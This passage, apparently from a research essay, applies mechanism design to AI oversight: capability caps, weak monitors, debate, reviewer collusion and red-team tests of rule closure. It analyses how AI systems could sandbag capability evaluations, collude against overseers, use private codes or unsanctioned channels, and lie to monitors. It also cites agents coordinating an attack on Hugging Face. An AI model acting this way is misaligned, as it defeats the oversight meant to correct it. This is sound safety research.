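In the examples of Bergemann and colleagues, an action is a number a, and the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI learns θ and the human does not. The human's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the AI's is −(a − θ − b)², so the AI wants an action that is too high by its bias b. Without restrictions it chooses θ + b, and the human loses b². Under a cap k, it chooses θ + b or k, whichever is lower. If k is between b and 1, the human's average loss is

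kb² + (1 − k)³/3 − 2b³/3.

A tighter cap limits the effect of the bias but also stops the AI from taking high actions when they are right. For a bias b of up to one half, the best cap is 1 − b, which equals the average of θ over the cases where the cap binds. If b is 0.2, a cap of 0.8 reduces the loss from 0.04 to about 0.029.

The agent would exceed this cap 40% of the time if it could, so the cap is a blocking restriction. Any useful cap on this agent has to be blocking, because the agent has a single favourite action in each case and a tight restriction would have to leave that action available.

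Now suppose the designer faces one of two systems, with equal probability. The weaker can take actions up to 0.8 and the stronger up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4, and the designer knows which bias goes with which capability. Without a capability test, the designer has to set one cap for both. The best cap is about 0.71, which gives an average loss of 0.047.

If the stronger system is the less biased one, a test lowers the average loss to 0.042. The designer sets a cap of 0.6 after a low score and 0.9 after a high one, the same caps it would choose if it knew each system's capability. The stronger system has no reason to fail on purpose, because it would get a tighter cap. The weaker system would prefer the looser cap but can't score high enough to get it.

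If the stronger system is the more biased one, the designer would want to cap it at 0.6 and let the weaker one go up to its own limit of 0.8. But the stronger system would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. To prevent this, the cap for a high score must be at least as loose as the cap for a low score. The best policy of this kind gives both systems a cap of 0.71, so the test doesn't help.

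Bergemann and colleagues prove the corresponding results for a continuous range of capabilities, where b(c) is the bias of a system that can take actions up to c. A test is as good for the designer as knowing c if and only if the smaller of c and 1 − b(c) never falls as c rises. This condition always holds if bias falls with capability. If bias rises with capability, the test never improves on a single cap, though no cap is needed if c is below 1 − b(c) for every system. If bias first rises and then falls, the best policy sets one cap for a range of intermediate systems and a looser cap for systems that prove they are highly capable.

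Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies that tie deployment conditions to evaluated capability. In this model, a policy that gives looser limits to systems with lower scores encourages sandbagging. A designer who wants tighter limits for more capable systems therefore needs tests that a system can't fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues mention a technique that adds a little noise to an AI model to bring out hidden capabilities. The designer must also know how bias varies with capability, which may be harder to measure than capability itself.

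### A weak monitor over a stronger agent

In another of their examples, the human puts a weak monitor in charge of a strong actor. The monitor can't do the actor's work and doesn't learn θ, but it can observe the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has a bias w of its own and wants the action θ + w. The human gives it one of three powers:

- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes the fixed action ½.
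- **Permitted actions.** The monitor chooses the set of actions open to the actor.
- **Rewards.** The monitor chooses how the actor's reward depends on its action, though not on θ.

A monitor that can only approve or reject approves whenever (b − w)² is at most 1/12 + w². A monitor that sets rewards can reduce the actor's reward by 2(b − w) per unit of action. The actor then chooses θ + w, and the human's loss is w². The table gives the human's average loss when w is 0.1.

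| Monitor's power | Actor's bias is 0 | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

More power always lets the monitor get closer to what it wants, but this does not always help the human. A monitor that sets permitted actions forbids an unbiased actor to go below 0.2, because it prefers higher actions than the human does. It caps an actor with a bias of 0.3 at 0.9, while the human would choose a cap of 0.7. If the monitor can only approve or reject actors, it approves this one, although rejection would give the human a slightly smaller loss of 0.083. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise 0. The human then does best to give the monitor the power of approval when p is below about 9%, control over permitted actions when p is between about 9% and 12%, and control over rewards when p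 is higher.

Taking powers away from the monitor can't reduce the human's loss if the restriction is tight. When the monitor may set any rewards and the actor responds in its own interest, the monitor gets θ + w in every equilibrium, and the human loses w². A tight restriction leaves only equilibria from this set, so the human still loses w². Any restriction on the monitor that reduces this loss is therefore a blocking restriction.

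### Restricting the rewards that the monitor may set

Bergemann and colleagues construct such a restriction, which brings the human's loss down to zero. The human needs to know neither bias, only a bound W on the size of w. The monitor has to pick from a list with one reward schedule for each possible diagnosis d of the actor's bias. The schedule for d has three parts:

1. It permits all actions from 0 to 1 and charges the actor 2d per unit of action.
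2. It also permits two extreme actions, K and 1 − K, at the same charge per unit but with a bonus of (K − 1)².
3. It forbids all other actions.

K must exceed 1 + W + √(W² + 2W), which is about 1.56 when W is 0.1. If K is 1.8, the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, and the bonus is 0.64.

The charge makes the actor behave as if its bias were b − d. If the diagnosis is correct, the actor chooses θ and has no reason to take the extreme actions. If the monitor understates the bias, the actor sometimes wants an action above 1, and the bonus then makes 1.8 its best choice. If the monitor overstates the bias, the actor sometimes wants an action below 0 and takes −0.8.

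Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the list also includes a schedule for 0.2. An honest monitor loses 0.01, because the actor chooses θ instead of θ + 0.1. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, the actor chooses θ + 0.1, the monitor's preferred action, nine times in ten. But whenever θ is above 0.9, the actor chooses 1.8, which raises the monitor's average loss to about 0.056.

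A smaller lie doesn't help, because it reduces the benefit along with the risk. Bergemann and colleagues prove that for every w within the bound, the honest diagnosis is the monitor's only best choice. The actor's only best action is then θ, except when θ is exactly 0 or 1.

The list excludes the schedule that a biased monitor would otherwise choose, so the human has to enforce the list. This is easy because the human only has to check whether the monitor's schedule is on the list, not whether the diagnosis is right.

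However, the model assumes that the monitor observes the actor's bias perfectly. Suppose its diagnosis is wrong by 0.02, with equal probability in either direction, and the monitor doesn't realise this. The list contains schedules for these wrong diagnoses, so the monitor can still choose one. The actor then takes an extreme action 2% of the time, and the human loses about 0.0135 on average. If the same monitor could choose rewards freely, the human would lose only 0.0104. The restriction keeps the monitor honest by making wrong diagnoses lead to large losses, even when the errors are accidental.

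### Equilibria that honest rewards leave in place

The revelation principle concerns whether the desired outcome is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may also exist. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation, which would make every equilibrium give the desired outcome, for future work. They expect such work could help deter collusion among agents.

One of their own examples has a bad equilibrium. The state of the world is 0 or 1, with equal probability. In state 1, two agents both see the signal H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The human wants both agents to take the action that matches the state, but each agent prefers action 1. The rules require both to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. Payments cancel their preference for action 1 and add a score based on the two reports:

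| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

An agent that sees H believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent also saw H. If the other agent is honest, the first earns 5/9 on average by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H, so it earns 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium in which both agents always take the right action.

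But in another equilibrium, one agent always reports L and the other always reports H. Neither gains by switching, since the first's payoff would fall from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. Both agents then always take action 0, which is wrong half the time. Forbidding either report would end this equilibrium, but honest agents need both.

### Limiting the human to the answers that agents propose

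Sornwanee studies a rule that lets the human choose only among answers proposed by AI agents. Without the rule, a single agent that wants its answer chosen might name whichever answer the human already thinks most likely. With the rule, the human has to accept the agent's answer, so what the agent says depends only on whether it prefers the human to be right. It tells the truth if it does, and always lies if it prefers the human to be wrong.

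When several agents announce their answers in turn, the result also depends on the number of agents. Sornwanee's theorems cover debates in which there are two possible answers, the agents care only weakly about the human's accuracy, one answer is only slightly easier to argue for than the other, and there are enough rounds of evidence to outweigh the human's initial beliefs. Each agent foresees how later agents will respond, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Reasoning backward from the last agent confirms the results under these conditions.

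With an odd number of agents, the answer with more backers wins, and the agents' slight preference determines which answer they all give. With an even number, they can split equally, in which case the human chooses the answer that is easier to argue for. That answer therefore needs one fewer backer to win, and all the agents support it. In the earlier example, three agents slightly preferred the human to be wrong. If a fourth joined them and the truth were easier to argue for, they would all tell the truth. If the agents instead prefer the human to be right but the falsehood is easier to argue for, adding a fourth agent changes the outcome from always right to always wrong.

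With two possible answers, the limit on the human has an effect only when the agents all give the same answer, as they do in all these equilibria. Otherwise the human can choose either one. A human who realised that the three agents in the earlier example were all giving the wrong answer would want to break the rule and choose the other one. A designer who is unsure of the agents' motives, or of which answer is easier to argue for, can't tell whether the limit will help.

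### Closure along a chain of overseers

In a chain of oversight, each system's strategy is a plan that includes a response to every instruction it might receive from above. For the earlier proof to apply to the whole chain, closure has to hold for these plans at every level, whatever permitted plans the other levels follow. If agents randomise, closure must also hold against mixtures of those plans. A restriction on the whole chain then adds no equilibria.

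If closure fails slightly at several levels, the errors do not add up. Suppose the agent at level i could gain at most δᵢ by breaking the rules. Then the earlier bound for almost closed restrictions applies with δ equal to the largest δᵢ, because an ε-equilibrium considers only one agent changing strategy at a time.

Designers can also check each level separately, provided that each check covers everything the other levels could do without restrictions. This works because bans at other levels only remove cases from the check. Checking a level only against the behaviour the designer expects from the others is risky.

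Suppose a designer forbids the actor to take the extreme actions 1.8 and −0.8 in the monitor's list. Under an honest monitor the actor never uses them, so the ban doesn't change what it does. But closure also has to hold for the schedules that a dishonest monitor might pick. If the monitor reports a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the actor would take 1.8 in a tenth of cases if it could, and the ban lowers its average payoff by 0.008.

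This small failure of closure changes what the monitor does. When the extreme actions are forbidden, the monitor loses only about 0.0003 by understating the bias, instead of 0.056. It loses 0.01 by being honest, so it understates the bias, and the human's loss rises from zero to about 0.009. Like refutations in debate, the extreme actions act as deterrents even though nobody takes them in equilibrium.

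The bound above implies that the same behaviour is also a 0.008-equilibrium when the extreme actions are available. An imperfectly trained actor might fail to take them, and an actor colluding with the monitor could avoid them deliberately. Both systems would prefer this behaviour to honest play, because the monitor gets almost exactly its preferred outcome and the actor's charge is lower. A larger K would increase what the actor loses by avoiding the extreme actions, but it would also make each mistaken diagnosis more harmful.

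Restrictions at one level may also depend on reports from another. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies a setting with two agents in which each cares only about their own action, and the actions open to one depend on the other's report. Under such a rule, a designer has to check closure for every set of permitted actions that the reports could produce, including those that only a false report would produce.

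If each system sees the instructions from above before it chooses, the designer can check the chain by working backwards from the actor at the bottom, as in other games played in turns. If the designer adds a rule for the actor, they have to repeat the check for every level above it, because each overseer chooses its instructions based on the responses it expects.

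## Adding messages instead of removing them

A restriction cannot remove a bad equilibrium if honest agents need the same messages. For example, two reviewers might always write "sound", but honest reviewers also need to be able to write it. Economists studying such problems in the 1980s often added messages instead. They gave an agent a new option that was worth taking only if the others were following the bad equilibrium.

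Full implementation means that every equilibrium gives the desired outcome. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) divides this into two requirements: the desired outcome must be an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium may lead to any other. The first is easy to meet if three or more agents all know the facts. The designer asks each agent to report the facts, then acts on any report that all the agents, or all but one, agree on. No agent can change the outcome by being the only one to dissent, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly. But for the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to give the same false report.

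### Two managers who hold back

Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, found a bad equilibrium in a contract for two managers. Glover (2012) explains the case in detail in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*. Each manager knows whether their own production costs are low or high. The firm wants full output from a low-cost manager and reduced output from a high-cost one, so a manager's output serves as a report of their costs. The managers' costs tend to be similar, so the firm checks each report against the other and pays less for reduced output if the other manager produces in full.

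Suppose low and high costs are equally likely, and the managers' costs match three-quarters of the time. Full output takes effort worth 5 to a low-cost manager and 10 to a high-cost one, while reduced output takes effort worth 2 and 4, respectively. The payments below are invented and are measured by their worth to the manager.

| Own output | Other produces in full | Other reduces output |
|---|---|---|
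| Full | 6 | 6 |
| Reduced | 1 | 5 |

If the other manager is honest, a low-cost manager keeps 1 after effort by producing in full, but would only break even with reduced output, which pays 2 on average. A high-cost manager breaks even with reduced output and would lose 4 with full output. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if both managers always reduce output, each receives 5, so a low-cost manager keeps 3 and a high-cost manager keeps 1. Neither gains by switching, and both do better than under honesty. Two AI systems could hold back in the same way if their rewards depended on comparing their results. The firm can't forbid reduced output, because high-cost managers need it.

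Demski and Sappington's remedy was to make honesty a dominant strategy for one of the managers. If that manager earns 5 for reduced output when both hold back, he would have to earn at least 8 for full output when only the other holds back. Glover notes that dominant strategies cost the firm more when managers dislike risk.

*Stopping Agents from "Cheating"* (Ma, Moore and Turnbull, 1988) gives a remedy that costs the firm nothing extra. The firm offers one manager extra output options, and that manager's choice signals how much the other is cheating. With the numbers above, one extra option is enough. Manager A may produce in full and bet that manager B will reduce output. A then receives 10 if B does and 3 if B produces in full.

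1. Let p be the probability that B reduces output. After effort, a low-cost A keeps 4p − 1 from reduced output, 1 from full output and 7p − 2 from the bet. Reduced output beats full output only if p is above one half, and beats the bet only if p is below one third. It is therefore never A's best choice.
2. A therefore reduces output only when A's costs are high, which a low-cost B expects one time in four. B would keep nothing on average by reducing output and keeps 1 by producing in full, so B produces in full.
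3. A low-cost A now expects B to reduce output only one time in four. The bet would lose 0.25 on average, so A doesn't take it.

High-cost managers always do best with reduced output. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, even if managers randomise, and nobody bets. The example pays low-cost managers 1 more than the minimum needed for honesty. Ma and colleagues' scheme avoids this surplus but offers a continuum of extra output levels.

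The original contract is equivalent to the larger one with the bet forbidden. This restriction is not tight, because it adds the equilibrium in which both managers hold back. If betting were allowed, a low-cost A would gain 2 by betting instead.

### When extra messages can work

In *Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms*, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990) start with a mechanism in which agents report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium, then add messages to remove the other equilibria. They show that if a mechanism with only the desired equilibrium outcomes exists, a designer can build one this way.

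Sometimes no mechanism works. In 1977 Eric Maskin found a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, that must hold for a mechanism to work when the agents all know the facts and play a Nash equilibrium. If an outcome x is right in one situation and wrong in another, there must be some agent and some alternative a such that the agent likes x at least as much as a in the first situation but prefers a in the second.

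Palfrey gives a short proof. If some messages form an equilibrium that produces x when x is right, no agent can get an outcome it prefers by changing its message. When x is wrong, the same messages must not be an equilibrium, so some agent must prefer another outcome that it could get by changing its message. That agent's preferences must therefore differ between the two cases, however many messages the designer adds.

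Palfrey's version of the judgment of Solomon fails the condition. Alpha and Beta both claim a baby. The true mother would rather give up the baby than see it cut in half, and the other woman has the opposite preference. Alpha always ranks getting the baby herself first. Beta ranks that outcome third if Alpha is the mother, but second if Beta is. So if the mother is Beta instead of Alpha, giving the baby to Alpha is wrong, even though neither woman ranks that outcome lower than before. Solomon therefore can't design a mechanism whose Nash equilibria always give the baby to its mother.

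The condition is a serious obstacle for oversight. Suppose two reviewers know whether a program is faulty, care only about their rewards, and can send the same messages either way. If the rewards depend only on those messages, the reviewers have the same preferences whether the program is sound or faulty, so extra messages can't make correct verdicts the only equilibrium outcome. The managers differ because their costs affect how much they dislike producing in full. Extra messages could work for reviewers if the rewards also depended on a later test, or if the reviewers could present verifiable evidence. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) extends the theory to agents who can support their statements with hard evidence, and to goals that depend on more than the agents' preferences.

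Taking turns can also help. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show that mechanisms with at most three stages can achieve almost any goal, including ones that fail Maskin's condition, usually if there is something like money to reward agents with. In Palfrey's example, a committee should choose option a if its third member prefers a to c, and option b if that member prefers c to a. The third member ranks b last in both cases, so the goal fails Maskin's condition. Palfrey's solution lets the first member, who ranks the options a, b, c, either choose b or let the third member choose between a and c. The first member lets the third choose only when expecting a. But this relies on subgame perfection, because in another Nash equilibrium the third member threatens to choose c even when preferring a, so the first chooses b. As with the reviewer who threatens to reject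 untested code, training may not rule out such threats.

*Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) studies how a designer may remove bad equilibria by giving agents more information about one another. An overseer who separates reviewers to stop them from coordinating may therefore also stop them from noticing each other's lies.

### Mechanisms that remove best replies

Maskin also proved that, with three or more agents, his condition is sufficient if every outcome that all but one of the agents rank first satisfies the goal. In the mechanism used in the proof that Palfrey presents, each agent reports the facts, an outcome and a whole number. If more than one agent dissents, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it named. Anyone unhappy with the result can name a higher number, so such disagreements can't be stable unless nearly everyone already has their favourite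 outcome.

The economist Matthew Jackson criticised such integer games in 1992. They remove bad equilibria by leaving agents without a best reply, which gives little indication of what the agents would actually do. Training AI systems on an integer game might push the numbers up without end. Glover describes a version of the managers' remedy with the same flaw. A manager can always improve a bet by moving output a little closer to the ordinary reduced level, but output at exactly that level no longer counts as a bet. The single bet in the example above does not have this problem, because A always has a best reply.

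Glover's own approach rewards agents for confessing rather than for informing on each other. In one of his examples, two managers each choose whether to work, at a personal cost of 1, or to shirk. A manager receives a bonus of 10 if their division succeeds and the other fails. Each manager has a 10% chance of the bonus if both work or both shirk. If only one works, that manager has a 15% chance and the other has none. Both working is an equilibrium in which each manager's expected payoff is zero, but both shirking is also an equilibrium and gives each an expected payoff of 1. Doubling the bonus would make working a dominant strategy but also double the firm's costs.

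Instead, the firm asks each manager to predict whether their own division will succeed. It pays a small amount ε for correctly predicting success and 1.2ε for correctly predicting failure. A division succeeds at least 65% of the time if its manager works and only half the time if its manager shirks, so managers do best to predict success if they work and failure if they shirk. If one manager predicts failure, the firm doubles the other's bonus, which makes it worthwhile for the other to work. The only strategy that survives is to work and predict success. A manager can work this out knowing only that the other will not use a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that another strategy always beats. The firm can make ε, and so its extra costs, as small as it likes.

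A tiny ε makes the mechanism fragile, though. If both managers shirk and predict success, each would gain only 0.1ε by confessing, and no other change of strategy would gain more. When ε is 0.01, these strategies form a 0.001-equilibrium in which each manager keeps about 1, compared with 0.008 under honest play. Training that stopped slightly short of an exact equilibrium could end there. A larger ε would give more protection but cost more.

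Other mechanisms assume that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. Palfrey and Srivastava prove in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* that, under this assumption, any goal compatible with honest reporting is the only equilibrium outcome of some mechanism, provided that agents' preferences depend only on their own private information. But Velez and Brown (2019) cite many experiments in *Empirical equilibrium* in which people keep choosing weakly dominated strategies even when they have a dominant one. Field data on career and school choices show the same pattern.

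Velez and Brown therefore propose a different test of whether an equilibrium is plausible. A Nash equilibrium is an empirical equilibrium if it is the limit of behaviour in which agents choose one action more often than another only if the first has a higher expected payoff. An agent can never choose a dominated action more often than the action that dominates it, but it may choose the dominated action up to half the time. In the earlier game that rewards two reviewers only if both flag a fault, flagging dominates silence, so neither would stay silent more than half the time. The equilibrium in which both always stay silent is therefore not an empirical equilibrium.

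A mechanism that works only if agents never use dominated strategies may fail this test. But the evidence comes from people, so developers would have to check whether trained AI systems choose messages with higher payoffs more often.

### Two messages or many

In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how many messages to allow if the worst equilibrium is the one that occurs. In the model, an agent knows the state of the world and sends a free message to a principal, who chooses an action between 0 and 1. The agent prefers higher actions whatever the state, just as an AI system might seek approval whether or not its work is sound. The principal first announces a plan that assigns each message an action or a lottery over actions. With probability χ, the plan determines the action. Otherwise, the principal reads the message and chooses the action that seems best. Iakovlev interprets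 this as an algorithm handling a share χ of cases and a person handling the rest.

The model assumes that the agent does not always send the same message. Iakovlev acknowledges that the paper's mechanisms cannot remove the equilibrium in which it does. Even with this assumption, a principal who always or never follows the plan is guaranteed no more than they would get without communication, because the agent can choose its messages at random.

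Partial commitment can prevent this. Suppose the state is low or high, χ is one half, and the plan sets the action to 0 after "low" and 1 after "high". The agent uses both messages only if both give it the same expected payoff. The plan gives "high" an advantage of 1, so the principal's own choices must give "low" an advantage of 1. This happens only if the principal takes "low" as proof that the state is high, and "high" as proof that it is low. In the only equilibrium the model allows, the agent always reports the opposite of the truth, and the principal knows this.

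However, the principal may not benefit from this information. If the states are equally likely and losses are squared errors, the average loss is 0.5, because the plan always chooses the wrong action. Ignoring the agent and always choosing ½ would lose only 0.25. A better plan can use the information, for example by offering lotteries that some agents dislike. In Iakovlev's insurance example, the company gets about 0.21 without communication. Asking one yes-or-no question guarantees about 0.23, while asking for the applicant's exact type gives about 0.27 in the best equilibrium but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

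Iakovlev's main theorem establishes that two messages are enough for the best guarantee, however many states there are. It requires two conditions besides partial commitment:

- The agent could not gain from free messages if the principal made no commitment.
- When the agent uses two messages, the principal's free choices give it a payoff after each. Only one pair of such payoffs has the largest possible gap.

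Adding messages has two opposing effects. It allows more equilibria, so the worst one may be worse. But an unused message also gives the agent a fallback, because the plan would still reward the agent with probability χ if it sent that message. No equilibrium can give the agent less than this fallback. Under the theorem's conditions, a longer list of messages is never better than the best list of two, even with these fallbacks.

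In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor asks a bank whether its standards are low, intermediate or high. Whenever truthful answers are an equilibrium, there is another equilibrium in which high and intermediate banks both answer "intermediate", while low banks answer "intermediate" or "high" at random. The auditor's free choices give the bank the same payoff in both equilibria, so no change of plan can remove one and keep the other.

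The best two-message mechanisms are also sensitive to χ. In the example with low and high states, if χ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the principal's free choices would have to give "low" an advantage of 1.5, which is impossible when actions lie between 0 and 1. The agent would always send "high", and the principal would learn nothing. An overseer who reviews slightly fewer cases than planned could lose all the information, so it would be safer to plan for a χ slightly below the theoretical best.

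The theorem supports using a short list of messages when a single AI system reports to a partly committed overseer, but it does not cover several agents who can expose each other's lies, as the managers do.

### What each approach requires

Forbidding a message requires the designer to find one that the bad equilibrium needs and honest agents don't, while adding a bet requires knowing how honest agents behave. For example, if the managers' costs were unrelated, a low-cost A would expect an honest B to reduce output half the time. Betting would then give A 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from full output without the bet, so A would bet against an honest B.

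An added message needs no enforcement, but the designer has to keep the promise to reward it. *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player* (Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström, 1997) studies designers who cannot commit to a mechanism. A human overseer who reconsiders the rewards after reading each report is in the same position, and an agent that doubts it will get the promised reward has little reason to bet.

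Adding messages can also require more reasoning from agents than removing them. In the earlier review game, forbidding vague reports makes the true report a reviewer's best choice whatever the other reviewer does. The managers' remedy works only if B realises that A will no longer hold back, and A then realises that betting against B would lose. Agents also never bet in equilibrium, so AI systems trained near it would have little practice in recognising when to bet.

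Collusion is a greater problem. If two low-cost managers both reduce output, they keep 3 each, or 6 in total. If A bets while B reduces output, A keeps 5 and B loses 1, for a total of 4. So managers who trust each other or share their pay would avoid the bet. Repeated dealings make trust easier because B can punish A later for betting. Glover cautions that most of this literature considers only a single period. Software can enforce a ban on certain messages even when agents collude, but the agents can still coordinate on the permitted ones.

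### A right to challenge

Letting agents challenge each other's claims combines the two approaches, because one agent's extra message makes another agent's message unprofitable. Glover describes a mechanism by Arya and colleagues in which agents can challenge what others say about them, but gain from it only if the others are lying. If the agents all know the facts and the designer can impose large penalties, two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies lead to the designer's ideal outcome.

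The same idea can help with reviewers who are rewarded for matching reports and always write "sound". Suppose one program in five is faulty, and a reviewer who searches a faulty program will find an input that makes it fail. The reviewer can submit that input as a challenge, which the overseer can check by running the program. An unsuccessful challenge reduces its sender's reward by 1. If both reviewers report "sound", each still earns 1. The rewards for a faulty program are as follows.

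| Own report | Other writes "sound" | Other submits a failing input |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 1 | −1 |
| Failing input | 3 | 1 |

Finding a failing input raises a reviewer's reward by 2, whatever the other does. Since one program in five is faulty, searching raises the reward by 0.4 per program on average. If the effort of searching lowers a reviewer's payoff by less than that, both reviewers search and the useless equilibrium disappears. The challenge has the effect of a ban on calling faulty programs sound, which the overseer couldn't enforce directly without knowing which programs are faulty. Similarly, in debate, the judge doesn't have to look for the problem in an overly sensitive argument because the opponent has the right to object to it.

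The challenge doesn't stop reviewers from agreeing to call sound programs faulty, so the overseer also needs to forbid reports of "faulty" without a failing input. This restriction is tight in that, when the other reviewer follows it, an unsupported "faulty" never earns more than a permitted report. The overseer can enforce it by checking that each "faulty" report includes an input.

The rewards have to reflect how common faults are. If only one program in 100 is faulty, searching is worth 0.02 per program, and the gain from finding a fault would have to be 40 instead of 2 to restore the original incentive. Reviewers who share their rewards could also collude by agreeing not to search, which would save them effort. They would gain nothing from staging a challenge, because the two rewards for a faulty program always add up to 2.

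A challenge also requires evidence that the overseer can check. If a reviewer is sure that a program is faulty but can't find an input that makes it fail, the reviewer can do no better under these rules than report "sound". A debater facing an obfuscated argument has the same problem.

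## Enforcing and testing a restriction on trained models

A rule requiring every fault report to include a failing input is easy to enforce, because the overseer can see whether the input is there. Agents can break other rules without anyone noticing, and the consequences depend on whether the rule is tight.

### When agents can break a rule

At an equilibrium of a tight restriction, no agent gains by breaking the rule, so the equilibrium survives even when enforcement fails. But the bad equilibria that the rule removed then become possible again. In the review game, a reviewer can identify the fault (T), blame a working line (L) or be vague (V). Banning V leaves only the equilibrium in which both reviewers send T, and neither would switch to V if the overseer stopped checking. However, if both sent V despite the ban, neither would have a reason to stop unless the overseer caught them.

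The overseer doesn't have to catch every vague report. Suppose it catches each one with probability c and gives no reward for those it catches. Against another vague report, V then earns 1.5(1 − c) on average, while T earns 1. If c is above one third, T is better and the useless equilibrium disappears, even though the overseer may still miss almost two thirds of vague reports.

A blocking restriction needs enforcement even at the equilibrium the designer wants. In the example of the 99 papers, a debater who has to defend a false claim wins about 74% of the time under the sensitivity limit. She would win 98% of the time if she broke the limit by claiming a majority of one, so she would always do so if the judge never noticed. If the judge notices with probability c and the debater then loses, breaking the limit wins with probability 0.98(1 − c), so c has to be at least 24% to deter her. Below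 that level the intended equilibrium no longer holds, whereas the equilibrium in which both reviewers send T needs no enforcement.

The difference between a blocking rule and a tight rule also matters after training. A developer might filter messages during training and drop the filter at deployment. If the agents keep learning, the effect of a blocking rule will tend to wear off, because an agent that tries the previously forbidden message gets more reward. The effect of a tight rule can last, as long as the agents don't change their behaviour together.

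### Permitted words with forbidden content

In the theory, messages are items on a list, and a designer can delete them one at a time. In natural language, a rule about form doesn't necessarily limit meaning, because an agent can express the same content in other words. Software can reject the sentence "some parts may need attention", but a reviewer could write instead that line 40 may fail on unusual inputs. That report looks like T but gives the overseer little more information than V. Requiring a failing input works better because the overseer can run it, however the report is worded.

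How much a disguised message matters depends on who has to understand it. An argument meant to mislead the judge must still do so after rewording, so the judge, or another AI system reading the transcript, has some chance of recognising it. The judge doesn't have to understand a message meant for another agent, so the agents could use a private code. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debate with a correct verdict can still convey information unrelated to the question. A designer can make codes harder to use by replacing free text with a short list of options, but a reviewer who finds several real faults still chooses which one to report, and that choice can also be a signal.

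Agents may also have channels that the rules don't cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A designer checking closure has to include in the message space every channel the agents can use. Otherwise, the result is weak evidence of how they will behave.

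### Collusion through permitted messages

Agents can also collude without sending anything forbidden. In the earlier example, two reviewers earn rewards for matching reports and may challenge a "sound" report with a failing input. One program in five is faulty. If searching for a fault lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.1 per program, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice | Other searches | Other doesn't search |
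|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Don't search | 0.6 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each reviewer does better by searching, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither searched. The only equilibrium is for both to search, which is what the overseer wants.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code. One program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. A reviewer built this way would skip the search if the other reviewer is a copy of it, and search otherwise. Two copies would both skip the search and earn 1 each. If one reviewer switched to a different program, the other would search, and the one that switched would earn at most 0.9. Skipping the search is therefore an equilibrium of this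 larger game, and the reviewers sustain it by writing only "sound".

Most AI systems know less than this about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues also model programs with partial information about their opponents. In their experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in a simple evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. A designer could therefore make collusion harder by limiting what reviewers know about each other, perhaps by using models from different developers.

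Duclaux and colleagues add that agents in recent incidents worked together even when this appeared individually irrational. Tightness does not protect against such behaviour, because it guarantees only that breaking a rule would not raise an agent's own payoff.

### Training an opponent to break the rule

A designer can estimate how far a restriction is from closure by training an agent to break it:

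1. Train all the agents under the rule until their payoffs level off, then freeze them.
2. Replace one agent with a copy that may break the rule, and train the copy against the frozen agents.
3. Train a second copy for just as long with the rule still in force.
4. Compare the payoffs of the two copies.

If the frozen agents are at an exact equilibrium of the restricted game, the free copy can gain at most δ, the largest advantage of a forbidden message over the best permitted one. The gain the designer measures therefore estimates δ from below.

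Training usually stops short of an exact equilibrium, so the free copy may also gain by making better use of permitted messages. The second copy, which obeys the rule, shows how much of the gain comes from this. Suppose the frozen debater wins 50% of the time, the obedient copy 53% and the free copy 58%. Breaking the rule is then worth about 5 percentage points, or possibly less if the obedient copy hasn't learned to use permitted messages as well as possible.

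Small gains take many debates to measure. With 1,000 debates for each copy, the difference between the copies' win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Reducing that to half a point takes 20,000 debates for each copy. The earlier example of prover-estimator debate allowed a gain of only about 0.00004. If every debate is either won or lost, measuring even one win rate to that precision would take more than 150 million debates.

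Finding no gain is weak evidence of closure, because the free copy may have failed to find the best forbidden message, or that message may not help against the frozen opponent. In the evidence game, A answers objection a, B answers objection b, and X answers both. If the frozen opponent always raises a, X gains nothing over A, though it would gain 1 against an opponent who mixes the two objections evenly. The designer should therefore repeat the test with opponents from several training runs.

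A large gain may also arise because the frozen agents never saw the forbidden message in training and respond to it badly, just as a reviewer who has seen only tested code might approve untested code. An agent that breaks the rule against these opponents does get the gain, but the gain might shrink if the opponents learned to respond to the message.

### Adding the omitted messages back

Poker programs have a version of this problem. In no-limit poker, a player may bet any amount up to everything they have. To make the game small enough to solve, programmers have often considered only a few bet sizes, which is known as action abstraction. The program's strategy then covers only those sizes, but its opponents can still bet other amounts.

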